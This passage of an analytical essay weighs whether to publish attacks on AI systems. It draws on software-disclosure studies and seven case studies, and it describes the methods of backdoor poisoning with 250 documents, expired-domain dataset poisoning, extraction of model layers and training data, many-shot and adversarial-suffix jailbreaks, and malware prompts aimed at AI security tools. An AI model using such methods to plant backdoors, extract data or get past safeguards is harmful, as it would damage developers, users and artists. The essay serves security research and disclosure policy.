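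The case for publication is stronger over a longer period. An attacker can save the protected pictures today and wait for somebody to discover the method, so the pictures will almost certainly lose their protection eventually, and keeping the attack secret mainly delays that loss. A ten-year delay may be worth a lot to a business whose secrets will be out of date by then, but it is worth less to an artist who will still be selling pictures in the same style.

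## What does the record of software security show, and does it carry over?

People debating whether to publish attacks on models often borrow conclusions from software security, though Shevlane and Dafoe warn that the two fields may be too different for those conclusions to carry over. Since the early 2000s, software security researchers have counted flaws, recorded attacks and tried to work out whether disclosure leads to more or fewer break-ins.

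### Does finding flaws make software safer?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla asked whether the effort spent on finding and publishing software flaws reduces break-ins. He compared two choices open to a researcher who has just found a flaw. If she tells the software's maker, the maker announces the flaw and releases a patch on the same day. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and break into computers whose owners haven't installed the patch. The cost of these break-ins is called *C*pub.

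If she says nothing, an attacker may find the same flaw later, with probability *p*. He and his associates then exploit it secretly, at a cost of *C*priv, until somebody notices and the maker publishes a patch. The public attacks follow as before. Disclosure therefore lowers the expected cost only if

*p* (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

Suppose the public attacks do 100 units of damage and the secret ones add 20. Disclosure then leads to 100 units of damage and silence to an expected 120 × *p*, where *p* is the chance of counterfactual possession, so disclosure is better only if *p* is above 83 percent. In the earlier calculation with a 95 percent fix, the threshold was about 12 percent. Rescorla's is higher because he expects a wave of attacks on unpatched computers after every disclosure, however good the patch is.

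To estimate *p*, he assumed that every undiscovered flaw in a program is equally likely to be found next. If a program has few flaws, discoveries will become rarer as the flaws run out, and somebody else will probably find any flaw that a researcher keeps quiet. If discoveries continue at the same rate for years, the program must have a very large number of flaws, and two people will seldom find the same one.

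Rescorla took his data from a public index of flaws run by NIST, as of May 2003. He selected programs with at least 20 listed flaws and looked up when each affected version had come out, which left him with 1,391 flaws he could date. He then examined Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39) separately. None of these operating systems showed a statistically significant decline in the rate of discovery. When he grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

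He also pooled all the data, which exaggerates any decline because a new program can't yet have old flaws. His fitted curve implies that people find half of the flaws within about 2.8 years, though the paper gives 2.5 years in one place and three and a half in another. Rescorla argued that even if attackers eventually found every flaw, silence would postpone the harm, and economists give later harm less weight than harm today. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, disclosure would reduce the total harm only if discovery by an attacker did at least 12 percent more harm than disclosure by a researcher. At a rate of 12 percent, it would have to do 52 percent more. Rescorla thought even a 10 percent difference unlikely, because secret attacks tend to be noticed, by one estimate within about a month.

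Rescorla's data can't show that searching for flaws is useless, because the samples were small and he had no measure of how hard people were searching. If more people examined a program as it became popular, they could keep finding flaws at a constant rate even as fewer remained. His assumption that people find flaws in random order also makes it look unlikely that two people will find the same one. A critic wrote to him on a mailing list that, in his experience, others were often likely to find the same flaws he did. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that nobody had studied enough.

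Later studies did not settle the question. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) looked for a decline in flaws in the OpenBSD operating system. A year later, Ozment and Stuart Schechter repeated the analysis with more data and found that flaws did become scarcer, but later and more slowly than Ozment had predicted. In 2017, Herr, Schneier and Morris published one estimate of the rediscovery rate, and Ablon and Bogart published a conflicting one.

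Rescorla limited his argument to the routine publication of new flaws of a familiar kind. He thought research into new classes of flaw and automatic ways of finding flaws could well be worthwhile.

### What attackers do after publication

Rescorla had to assume how attackers would respond to a disclosure. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, tried to measure that response. They used recordings from 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate users, set up only to attract attackers. The recordings covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers chose 328 flaws at random from the same public index that Rescorla used and searched the recordings for attacks on each one. Some of the flaws became public only later, so the researchers could also look for attacks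 made while those flaws were still secret.

They first compared how the number of attacks changed from one period to the next for secret, published and patched flaws. The comparison seems to contain a sign error. Between the third and fourth periods, attacks on published flaws without a patch fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day, but the calculation treats the change as a rise of 1.96. The table shows the original estimates, the estimates with that sign corrected, and the results of a regression that compares each flaw with itself at different times. All figures are changes in attacks per computer per day.

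| Event | Original comparison | With the sign corrected | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication without a patch | +0.74 | +0.25 | +0.11 |
| Patch for a flaw that was already public | −0.48 | +0.02 | +0.17 |
| Publication and patch together | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Publication is associated with more attacks under all three methods, but the estimates differ on how many more, and even on whether a patch for a known flaw reduces them. Arora and colleagues preferred a further model that accounts for the time since publication and since the patch. It predicts about 31 fewer attacks a day after such a patch, which is hard to believe when the average for every group of flaws was below one. The honeypots recorded attacks on only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few busy weeks could change any of these results. They also couldn't record attacks aimed at a particular company.

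When a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came after 40 days on average, compared with 16 days when a patch came out at the same time. Arora and colleagues concluded that patches help attackers write their tools. An attacker can compare a program before and after the patch to see what changed, then attack the computers that still run the old version.

Publicity may also make companies repair flaws sooner. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, which found that software makers released patches sooner when a flaw became public early, and sooner still when the disclosure came from CERT/CC, a center that coordinates reports of software flaws. But faster patches don't necessarily make products safer, and Rescorla knew of no good evidence that embarrassment leads companies to write better software in the first place.

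The largest of these studies, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), compared flaws whose finders had published everything immediately with flaws whose finders had first told the maker or security companies. It used a log of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, and found that full disclosure makes attacks start and end sooner without changing their total number.

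Mitra and Ransbotham also found that attacks reached a larger share of potential targets after full disclosure. Full disclosure could therefore increase the damage even though the total number of attacks did not change, since a first break-in at a new firm usually does more harm than another attempt on a firm that attackers have already hit. The effect was stronger in periods when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because attackers choose times when security staff are busy.

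The two researchers nevertheless declined to conclude on the LSE blog that limited disclosure is better. They reasoned that attackers give up on a flaw when attacks stop working, so attacks ending earlier suggests that firms protected themselves sooner. That is plausible, but the alerts recorded attacks, not whether firms were protected. The people who found the flaws also chose how to disclose each one, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of flaws they chose to publish in full.

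### How quickly attackers act

When a flaw is repaired matters most just after it is published. Rescorla cites a study by Browne and colleagues in which the total number of attacks on a flaw grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. By that pattern, half of the attacks in the first four months happen in the first month. Arora and colleagues caution that the study covered very few flaws. Browne and colleagues also found relatively few break-ins while only a description of a flaw was public, and far more once attackers could get a tool that exploited it.

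Researchers often publish proof-of-concept code, a working demonstration that a flaw can be exploited, and attackers can turn it into a tool for their own attacks. SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* describes React2Shell, a critical flaw in React Server Components, which developers use to build websites. The flaw let an attacker run commands on somebody else's server. In December 2025, attackers used public proof-of-concept code for the flaw, and within hours they had targeted more than 50 organizations.

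Douglas McKee, who wrote the column and works for the security company Rapid7, still favors publishing such code. He argues that skilled attackers will write their own if the flaw is valuable enough, and that secrecy keeps defenders from testing their protections. Defenders can also give the code to an AI model, which may take only seconds to write rules for detecting the attack. Those rules don't protect anyone until a company installs them, however, and McKee doesn't measure how long that takes. He concedes that published code also equips people who couldn't have written it. The React2Shell case doesn't show how many of the 50 organizations would have been attacked without the published code.

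Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on research that compared how quickly attackers exploited flaws and how quickly defenders patched them over 15 months. Attackers were faster in about nine of those months, and defenders were faster in the other six. Some companies had not installed the patch before the attacks began, whether the patch or the attack code had come out first.

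The difference between 16 days in 2003 and a few hours in 2025 doesn't establish a trend, because the first figure is an average over a small sample of flaws and the second comes from one notorious case. But models such as Mythos can now turn known flaws into working attacks, which is good reason to expect a shorter interval than when people had to write every tool themselves.

### What a repair removes

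A software patch usually removes one flaw completely and leaves the others in place. In the honeypot study, the makers had never released a patch for 77 of the 328 flaws. Repairs to models tend to be broader but less complete, since a classifier trained on variations of one jailbreak can block related attacks but may miss some rewordings.

This weakens one of Rescorla's objections, that patching a single flaw is unlikely to make much difference when a program has thousands more. A report about a jailbreak may be more useful if it lets the developer block a whole family of attacks. It is most useful when it leads to a design change, as when Anthropic began to examine questions and answers together.

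Software attacks ended sooner after full disclosure, apparently because firms had installed protections that worked. Incomplete repairs also make this finding less likely to carry over to machine learning. Someone whose jailbreak stops working can change a few sentences and try again, which is much easier than finding another flaw in a patched program. Publishing a jailbreak may therefore make attacks start sooner without making them end sooner.

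The finding that tools matter more than descriptions probably carries over, but the two are harder to separate. A programmer may need days to turn a description of a software flaw into working code, whereas a reader can use a jailbreak just by copying its text. Publishing the exact wording of a jailbreak is therefore closer to publishing attack code than to publishing a description.

### How the repair reaches users

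In the software studies, the delay between a patch's release and its installation causes much of the harm, but the developer of a hosted model can repair it for every user at once. Rescorla noted that his calculation would change if companies could fix flaws without disclosing them. He thought makers of closed-source programs might manage this, but he had heard persistent rumors that attackers took patches apart to identify the flaws. Because the repair to a hosted model stays on the developer's servers, attackers have no patch to study and no unrepaired copies to attack, though they can notice that an old jailbreak no longer works. The finding that patches help attackers therefore probably doesn't apply to hosted models.

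This greatly changes Rescorla's calculation. In the example above, public attacks cost 100 and secret ones added 20. Suppose the researcher warns the developer of a hosted model, waits for a repair that stops 95 percent of the public attacks, and only then publishes. *C*pub falls from 100 to 5. Silence now costs 25 × *p*, so the value of *p* above which disclosure is better falls from 83 percent to 20 percent. With a threshold this low, the disputed rate at which attackers rediscover flaws could determine whether to publish.

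Open-weight models are at the other extreme. Owners of ordinary software are slow to install patches, but an attacker with his own copy of a model will never install them, so Rescorla's pessimism about disclosure is at least as justified for that copy as it is for ordinary software.

Some companies also keep retraining their models on new data, and Musser and colleagues point out that weaknesses in such systems may be short-lived. A weakness could disappear during an embargo without anyone repairing it, and the next round of training could bring it back. Rescorla's approach of counting the flaws in each release of a program as a fixed set would not work for a model that changes every week.

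Even with hosted models, people have to read the reports, decide which ones matter and train the fix. The finding that full disclosure spreads attacks more in busy periods could therefore apply to hosted models too. A small safety team that receives fifty jailbreaks in a week will probably take longer to fix some of them.

### Whose products have the flaw

When several products in Rescorla's data had the same flaw, it usually came from code they shared, either because one product had descended from another or because they included the same component. Occasionally two groups of programmers had made the same mistake independently. For instance, Internet Explorer and the Linux desktop KDE both omitted the same check on security certificates. Such cases were so rare that Rescorla treated them as part of his margin of error.

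In machine learning, adversarial examples and jailbreaks often work on models that different companies have built separately, so a finder can't list the affected products by checking who uses which component and has to try the attack on each model. The benefit of releasing a patch and an announcement together also depends on everyone having the patch. If a jailbreak works on four companies' models and only one company has fixed its model, publication exposes the other three much as full disclosure would.

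### When are two jailbreaks the same?

All these studies depend on knowing whether two reports describe the same flaw. Software flaws have identification numbers in a public catalog, so researchers can count how many people reported the same one. Suppose one person gets a chatbot to explain a scam by asking it to speak as a pirate, and another succeeds by asking for a retired bank robber. If researchers define a jailbreak by its exact wording, these are two flaws and rediscovery hardly ever happens, but if they define it by technique, thousands of people have rediscovered the same flaw.

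For decisions about disclosure, it makes most sense to treat two jailbreaks as the same if one repair would block both, because the decision depends on whether attackers already have something that the repair would stop. By that standard, rediscovery is probably common for simple tricks and much rarer for methods that take weeks to develop, but the rediscovery rate for software flaws can't be applied to jailbreaks. Research groups have sometimes found the same attack at about the same time, which shows that experts rediscover attacks but not how often criminals would have found them.

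Rescorla could count discoveries but could not measure the work behind them. For machine learning, the AI Security Institute has measured that work by timing how long an expert needed to break each of two leading systems. Rescorla also followed single releases of software as they aged, so he could not have detected a benefit that appeared only in the next product. Model developers may well learn the most from published attacks when they build a new model.

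## What happened when attacks were published?

The software studies each compared hundreds of flaws. For machine learning, most of the evidence comes from individual cases in which researchers explained whom they warned, what they withheld and why. Seven well-documented cases cover poisoning, extraction and jailbreaks, and include one attack on a tool that artists use to protect their work.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

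Research on poisoning language models' training text had usually assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of it, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption they should be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers.

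Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

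For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. An attacker who had to control 0.1 percent would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples they needed hardly changed when they used a hundred times as many clean ones.

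The weakness isn't specific to one product, so the researchers had no patch to wait for. They mention no advance warning to other developers in their ethics statement. They published their method and results but withheld their code and data. They also found a partial remedy in further training on clean text, which slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

The study didn't test whether such backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models go through, or whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models. It would also be hard to tell whether anyone has used the finding since.

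### Does publishing the poisoning study favor defenders?

One of Anthropic's reasons for thinking so is that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. With jailbreaks, the defender moves first. But moving second helps only a defender who can find the poison. The largest models trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents of this length, and ordinary tests won't reveal a backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger. A filter could probably catch the gibberish in this experiment, but an attacker with a subtler aim could use normal prose. Attackers also get another chance whenever a developer collects new text for its next model.

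Anthropic also argued that the exact number of documents matters little to attackers, because their main difficulty is getting any page into the training data, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. The study's results cast some doubt on this. When the researchers put more poisoned samples into each training step, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because a model has to be trained on the poison in many separate steps. One long page may therefore work less well than 250 short ones. Anthropic's announcement also describes the attack as far more accessible if it takes 250 documents rather than millions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the number matters little.

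A better reason is that defenders should know about attacks they had thought impossible. Suppose an attacker plants 25,000 poisoned documents and a developer's filter removes 99 percent of them. The remaining 250 are such a small share of the data that, under the old assumption, the developer could ignore them. The study shows that they may be enough for the attack to work. A developer who knows this will look for a filter that catches nearly all poisoned documents, or for ways to test the finished model.

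The researchers also limited what attackers could learn. They used a type of attack that had already been published, and they never demonstrated one that worked from start to finish on a commercial model. Publishing the finding probably helped defenders more than attackers, mainly because it corrects a mistake that could have made defenders careless. It may still have encouraged some attackers who would have given up if they had thought they needed 155,000 documents.

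### Buying expired web domains

Poisoning training data can also be cheap. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied large image datasets that consist only of web addresses and captions. The maintainers don't distribute the pictures because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each user downloads them from the listed addresses, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then some of the domains have lapsed, and anyone who buys one can serve different pictures to later users.

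An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million, by buying lapsed domains for $60 a year. The researchers examined ten datasets and bought six lapsed domains from each. They answered every request for a picture with an error message, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture as intended 60 percent of the time.

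Carlini's group warned the maintainers of all ten datasets and recommended publishing a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Six of the datasets now have these hashes, and Carlini writes that the maintainers added the checks before his group went public. The group also added an option to check hashes to the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests the group had logged.

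The researchers also told Wikipedia's operators about a related attack. Wikipedia regularly releases copies of all its articles, which many developers train on, and it copies the articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the copy would preserve the edit even if a volunteer removed it from the site minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5 percent of English articles this way, though they made no edits to test it. They recommended copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back until editors had time to correct it.

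Checking hashes stops the domain attack completely, but it also rejects images that someone has only resized or compressed. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all presumably harmless. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep them, but attackers can design malicious images that still match.

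Carlini and colleagues published the full method and found no sign that anyone had used it before them. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and begun serving different pictures. The only match belonged to a domain reseller showing advertisements.

Direct warnings seem to have done more than publication. Most of the maintainers the researchers contacted added hashes or already had them, but three large datasets that appeared after the paper had none. Having hashes also isn't enough if download tools ignore them. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, and nearly all the tools people used to download them didn't check the hashes.

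### Extracting part of a production language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of commercial models through the interface that paying customers use (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). A language model turns its input into a list of internal numbers, and the last layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the list has only a few thousand numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently.

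Suppose a toy model has one internal number and three tokens, and its last layer multiplies the number by 2, 1 and −1. One prompt produces the scores 6, 3 and −3, and another produces 10, 5 and −5, each five-thirds of the corresponding score in the first list. If the scores for every pair of prompts are proportional in this way, an observer can infer that the model has one internal number and that the multipliers are in the ratio 2 : 1 : −1. With a real model, the observer collects thousands of lists of scores and calculates how many are independent. That count is the number of internal values, called the model's width. The observer can also recover the last layer from the same lists, up to a similar ambiguity of scale.

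Commercial services didn't show all the scores, but OpenAI's let customers see the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and raise the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could therefore bring hidden tokens into the top five a few at a time. For less than $20, the researchers extracted the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models. Finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost between $200 and $800, depending on the version. The researchers saw no obvious way to go beyond the last layer, and no immediate practical use for it.

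The researchers had OpenAI's permission before they began, and one of them worked there. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others on which a variant of the attack might work. They deleted the data after OpenAI confirmed the results. At OpenAI's request, they didn't publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they chose not to extract its full last layer. OpenAI and Google changed their services before the paper came out in March 2024. Among other defenses, the researchers had suggested blocking customers from raising scores and seeing probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive, though still possible.

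A week later, another group published almost the same attack, along with an estimate of the width that OpenAI had asked the first group to withhold. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had collected their data from GPT-3.5 Turbo between February 1 and 19, so they hadn't learned the method from the published paper. Their measurements gave a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data would push the measurement up.

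This is unusually clear evidence that others would have had the attack even if it hadn't been published. Carlini had expected someone to rediscover it because it follows from simple facts about language models and linear algebra, and a second group already had. But that group also consisted of researchers, so we can't tell from its success whether a competitor trying to steal a model would have found the method as soon.

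The two groups also disagreed about whether the leak was a flaw. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that customers could use it to detect when a company had quietly changed its model or was selling someone else's open-weight model as its own. They thought these benefits outweighed the harm to developers and saw no need for companies to change their interfaces. The changes that OpenAI and Google made to protect their models therefore also made these checks harder for customers.

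The scores that services still display can reveal other information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports an experiment limited to what an outsider could see through a standard interface. Using only the 20 highest scores, the researchers could predict details of the input unrelated to the question better than chance. This leak exposes the input rather than the model's parameters, so it doesn't mean that the 2024 repairs failed.

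### Extracting ChatGPT's training data

In 2023, ChatGPT seemed to leak much less of its training data than other models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got almost no memorized text from it with existing extraction methods. They then found a kind of prompt that made it stop behaving like a chatbot and produce text typical of the internet, some of it word for word from its training data. With these prompts, the model produced memorized passages 150 times as often as it did under the older methods.

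OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so the researchers assembled nine terabytes of text from public collections and searched it for exact matches with the model's output. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for $200 in fees, and estimated that someone who spent more could recover over ten times as many. The training that made ChatGPT a polite assistant had hidden the memorized text without removing it.

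The researchers discovered the attack on July 11 and reported it to OpenAI on August 30. They gave the company 90 days, a standard period in software security, and published in late November. They also shared their findings with the developers of the other models they had studied. Carlini says he normally publishes attacks of this kind at once, because during a delay other people may train models on sensitive data and release them. He considered OpenAI a special case because it could change its service, so waiting could reduce the harm. But even a perfect block on these prompts would leave the memorized passages in the model, and somebody might find another way to extract them.

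In early August, before OpenAI had received the report, several people independently noticed the same odd behavior, and at least one posted about it publicly. Like Nasr and colleagues at first, they didn't realize that the strange text came from the training data. An attacker could therefore have read about the trick during the embargo, but would still have had to work out that it revealed training data. The paper mainly added that explanation, along with a way to check the output.

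That explanation was useful to many companies besides OpenAI. The prompts didn't work on any other commercial model the researchers tried, but any developer could learn that a chatbot's good behavior in ordinary tests isn't evidence that it has forgotten its training data. The researchers advised against using language models in privacy-sensitive applications without extreme safeguards. A hospital that wanted to train a chatbot on patients' records, for example, could follow that advice without knowing the prompts.

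### Many-shot jailbreaking

At the start of 2023, a typical language model could read about 4,000 tokens at once, about the length of a long essay. A year later, some could read a million. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that this growth made possible. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real question at the end. The model still refused when the prompt contained only a handful of these conversations, but it became increasingly likely to answer as the number rose to 256.

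The jailbreak worked on models from Anthropic and other companies. It exploits the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, which developers want their models to have. Anthropic found that adding examples improved performance on harmless tasks in much the same mathematical pattern as it increased the jailbreak's effectiveness. Larger models tend to be better at learning this way, and they were often easier to jailbreak.

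Before publishing, Anthropic confidentially briefed competing developers and academic researchers and tried several repairs on its own models. Training the model to refuse such prompts only meant that the attacker needed more conversations. Limiting the length of prompts would have stopped the attack entirely, but customers would have lost a valuable feature. Checking and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked much better, and in one test reduced the attack's success rate from 61 percent to 2 percent. That figure doesn't cover variations designed to get past the check, which Anthropic said it was still watching for.

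Anthropic published the method in April 2024 while still working on a fix, and gave four reasons. It wanted more people to look for a solution, and it hoped to encourage developers to share such attacks with one another. It thought others would soon discover the attack, if they hadn't already, because it was simple and shorter versions were already in the literature. It also believed that models could not yet cause catastrophic harm, and that researchers should deal with jailbreaks before more capable models arrived.

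The argument that others would rediscover the attack is stronger here than for most jailbreaks, since anyone who had read about the short version could try a longer one. Wanting more help is also reasonable, but the private briefings had already reached some of the people best able to provide it. The argument about catastrophic harm supported publication in 2024 but becomes weaker as models improve. A developer that found an equally simple jailbreak for a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 would need a better reason to publish it before having a reliable fix.

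What followed is only partly visible from outside. Anthropic's later classifiers also screen what users send, as the most successful repair did.

### From open-weight models to hosted ones

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied the idea behind adversarial images to jailbreaks. They used the parameters of open-weight models to calculate strings of characters that would make a model comply when added to a forbidden request. The strings looked mostly like nonsense to people. They searched for strings that worked on many requests and on more than one open-weight model. Some of these also worked on hosted models whose parameters the researchers had never seen, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude 2 resisted almost all of them.

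The researchers told the companies that ran the hosted models about the attack before publishing it in July 2023, and noted that some of their printed examples might stop working as a result. A company could easily block a particular string, but anyone with the method could calculate another. The researchers still released their code with the paper, arguing that the technique was straightforward, that similar ones had already been published, and that any determined team would have found it.

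The code saved attackers time even though similar work existed. It let people who couldn't have designed the search themselves produce new strings for as long as the method worked. An embargo couldn't have solved this, because the companies had no general fix to prepare.

Defenders also used the published attack, adopting it as a standard test for new defenses. Within weeks, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain et al., 2023) showed that a simple filter could catch the attack's strings because they were so unlike normal writing. Such a filter does nothing against jailbreaks in ordinary language, such as role-play. The attack's lasting importance is probably that it proved jailbreaks developed on open-weight models can transfer to hosted ones.

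### The dispute over Glaze

In the cases so far, the defenders were mostly companies and dataset maintainers. In the next case, they are artists who use Glaze, a tool that alters pictures slightly to make their style harder to imitate. A group led by Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, developed Glaze. The attack on it helps people who want to train models on the artists' pictures.

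In June 2024, Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr published *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They showed that simple methods, some already available as ordinary image-processing software, could defeat Glaze and similar tools. People who judged the results often couldn't tell that the training pictures had been protected. Carlini says his group sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors but didn't wait for a fix. Zhao's group released a new version of Glaze meant to resist the attack, but it couldn't protect pictures that artists had already posted with the old one.

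Zhao and his colleagues had never promised permanent protection. They warn on Glaze's website that a future method could overcome the tool and expose pictures it had once protected. They describe Glaze as a necessary first step that can give artists some protection until laws and regulations catch up. Their stated aim for Nightshade, a related tool, is to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that paying artists for a license becomes a realistic alternative. By this standard, a defense can be worth having even if an expert can break it. Most people who copy an artist's style aren't experts, but a paper showing which simple method works will save them from experimenting.

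Zhao also criticized Carlini personally, in messages on a public Discord server with 15,000 members. Carlini took them to mean that Zhao thought he didn't care about people or improving security. He replied that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys solving puzzles, but that the work is also important, since nobody can fix a system without knowing it's broken. He calls Glaze's aim noble but its approach fundamentally flawed, and he thought any delay would only have led more artists to rely on it.

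Zhao's position would be stronger if the attack had been hard to find. But when ordinary software can remove the protection, people who want to copy a style will probably discover this themselves, leaving only the artists unaware. An illustrator who learns that Glaze is weak can stop posting her pictures, but she may depend on those posts to find clients. If she would have posted them anyway, publishing the attack has reduced her protection against casual copiers and given her little in return. Carlini is probably right about artists who would have kept their work offline, and Zhao about those who could not, but nobody seems to have counted how many artists are in each group.

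### The seven cases compared

| Attack | Warned beforehand | Repair | What the researchers published | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning with 250 documents (2025) | No warning mentioned | No patch; clean training weakens some backdoors | Method and results, no code or data | Use would be hard to detect |
| Expired domains (2023) | Maintainers of ten datasets; Wikipedia's operators | Six datasets added hashes | Full method | Three later datasets lacked hashes |
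| Last layer of a production model (2024) | All services known to be vulnerable | OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces | Full method, without GPT-3.5 Turbo's width | Another group published a week later |
| ChatGPT's training data (2023) | OpenAI, 90 days ahead; developers of other models | OpenAI could block the prompts but not erase the memorized text | Full method | Others had already noticed the behavior |
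| Many-shot jailbreaking (2024) | Competing developers and academics | Checking prompts cut success from 61% to 2% in one test | Full method | Later classifiers also screen prompts |
| Transfer from open-weight models (2023) | Companies running the hosted models | Blocks on particular strings | Method and code | Became a standard test; filters catch the strings |
| Glaze (2024) | Zhao's group, with a draft | New version, for new pictures only | Full method | Older pictures stay exposed |

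These cases are a selected sample, because the researchers decided to publish in every one. Most of what we know about their reasons comes from their own accounts. Carlini is an author of six of the seven papers, so the table partly shows how one researcher handles disclosure.

Attacks that researchers withheld can't be counted. In the post defending his work on Glaze, Carlini mentioned a flaw in Berkeley's enrollment system that he believes he had never mentioned publicly before. He also wrote that he had held on to a flaw in Malaysia's immigration system for months because he couldn't find anyone to report it to. Companies may also be withholding attacks on their own models. If the most dangerous attacks are the most likely to be withheld, the published cases will make publication look safer than it would be for attacks in general.

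## Do real attackers use published attack research?

Researchers who publish an attack often predict what criminals will do with it, but they can rarely check whether they were right. Criminals, spies and terrorists do use some of the kinds of attack described in papers, but this alone is weak evidence that they read the papers, since they may have thought of the attacks themselves. Copying a published prompt or program is better evidence. The best evidence would be an attacker who failed without the publication and succeeded with it, and nobody seems to have documented such a case.

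### Attackers who guess

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers of machine-learning systems use simple tactics, while researchers study elaborate ones. Computing a gradient means calculating which way to change each part of an input to fool a model. The idea for the paper came from a research seminar that year, where several people from industry remarked that real attackers guess.

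Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose software uses machine learning to detect phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which experts then had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

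The sample contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would have excluded any attack good enough to make the detector confident in a wrong answer. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't yet prove their claim.

They attribute the simple tactics to the effort an attack takes. Researchers usually measure that effort by the number of queries and leave out the attacker's working time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608, but the third-place team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. A criminal who wants to start stealing passwords quickly might well prefer the attack with more queries. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing.

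Real systems also have more parts than the models in most papers. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop bulk attempts, including attacks that send many queries to learn from the answers. Spammers also don't get the verdict immediately, which makes it harder for them to work out which change helped.

The claim about gradients probably still holds for spam, malware and network intrusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new observations, but it gives sensible reasons. Intruders can't see the detector's parameters, and its owners don't let outsiders query it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers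 an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. This takes more attempts than using gradients, but much less expertise.

Anyone who can write a sentence can now attack a language model. In November 2025, Google described FRUITSHELL, a program that lets an intruder control somebody else's computer and contains prompts meant to stop AI security tools from recognizing it. Google had seen it used in real operations. FRUITSHELL is publicly available, so anyone who downloads it also gets the prompts. This is clear evidence that attackers use published code, though the code is malware rather than research, and its use doesn't show that the prompts work.

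### State-backed groups and criminals

Google's threat-intelligence staff reported in January 2025 that attackers had copied publicly available jailbreak prompts into Gemini, Google's chatbot, without success. The prompts were also available to Google, which may explain why they failed. The attackers may not have found them in research papers, since people also share such prompts on forums and social media.

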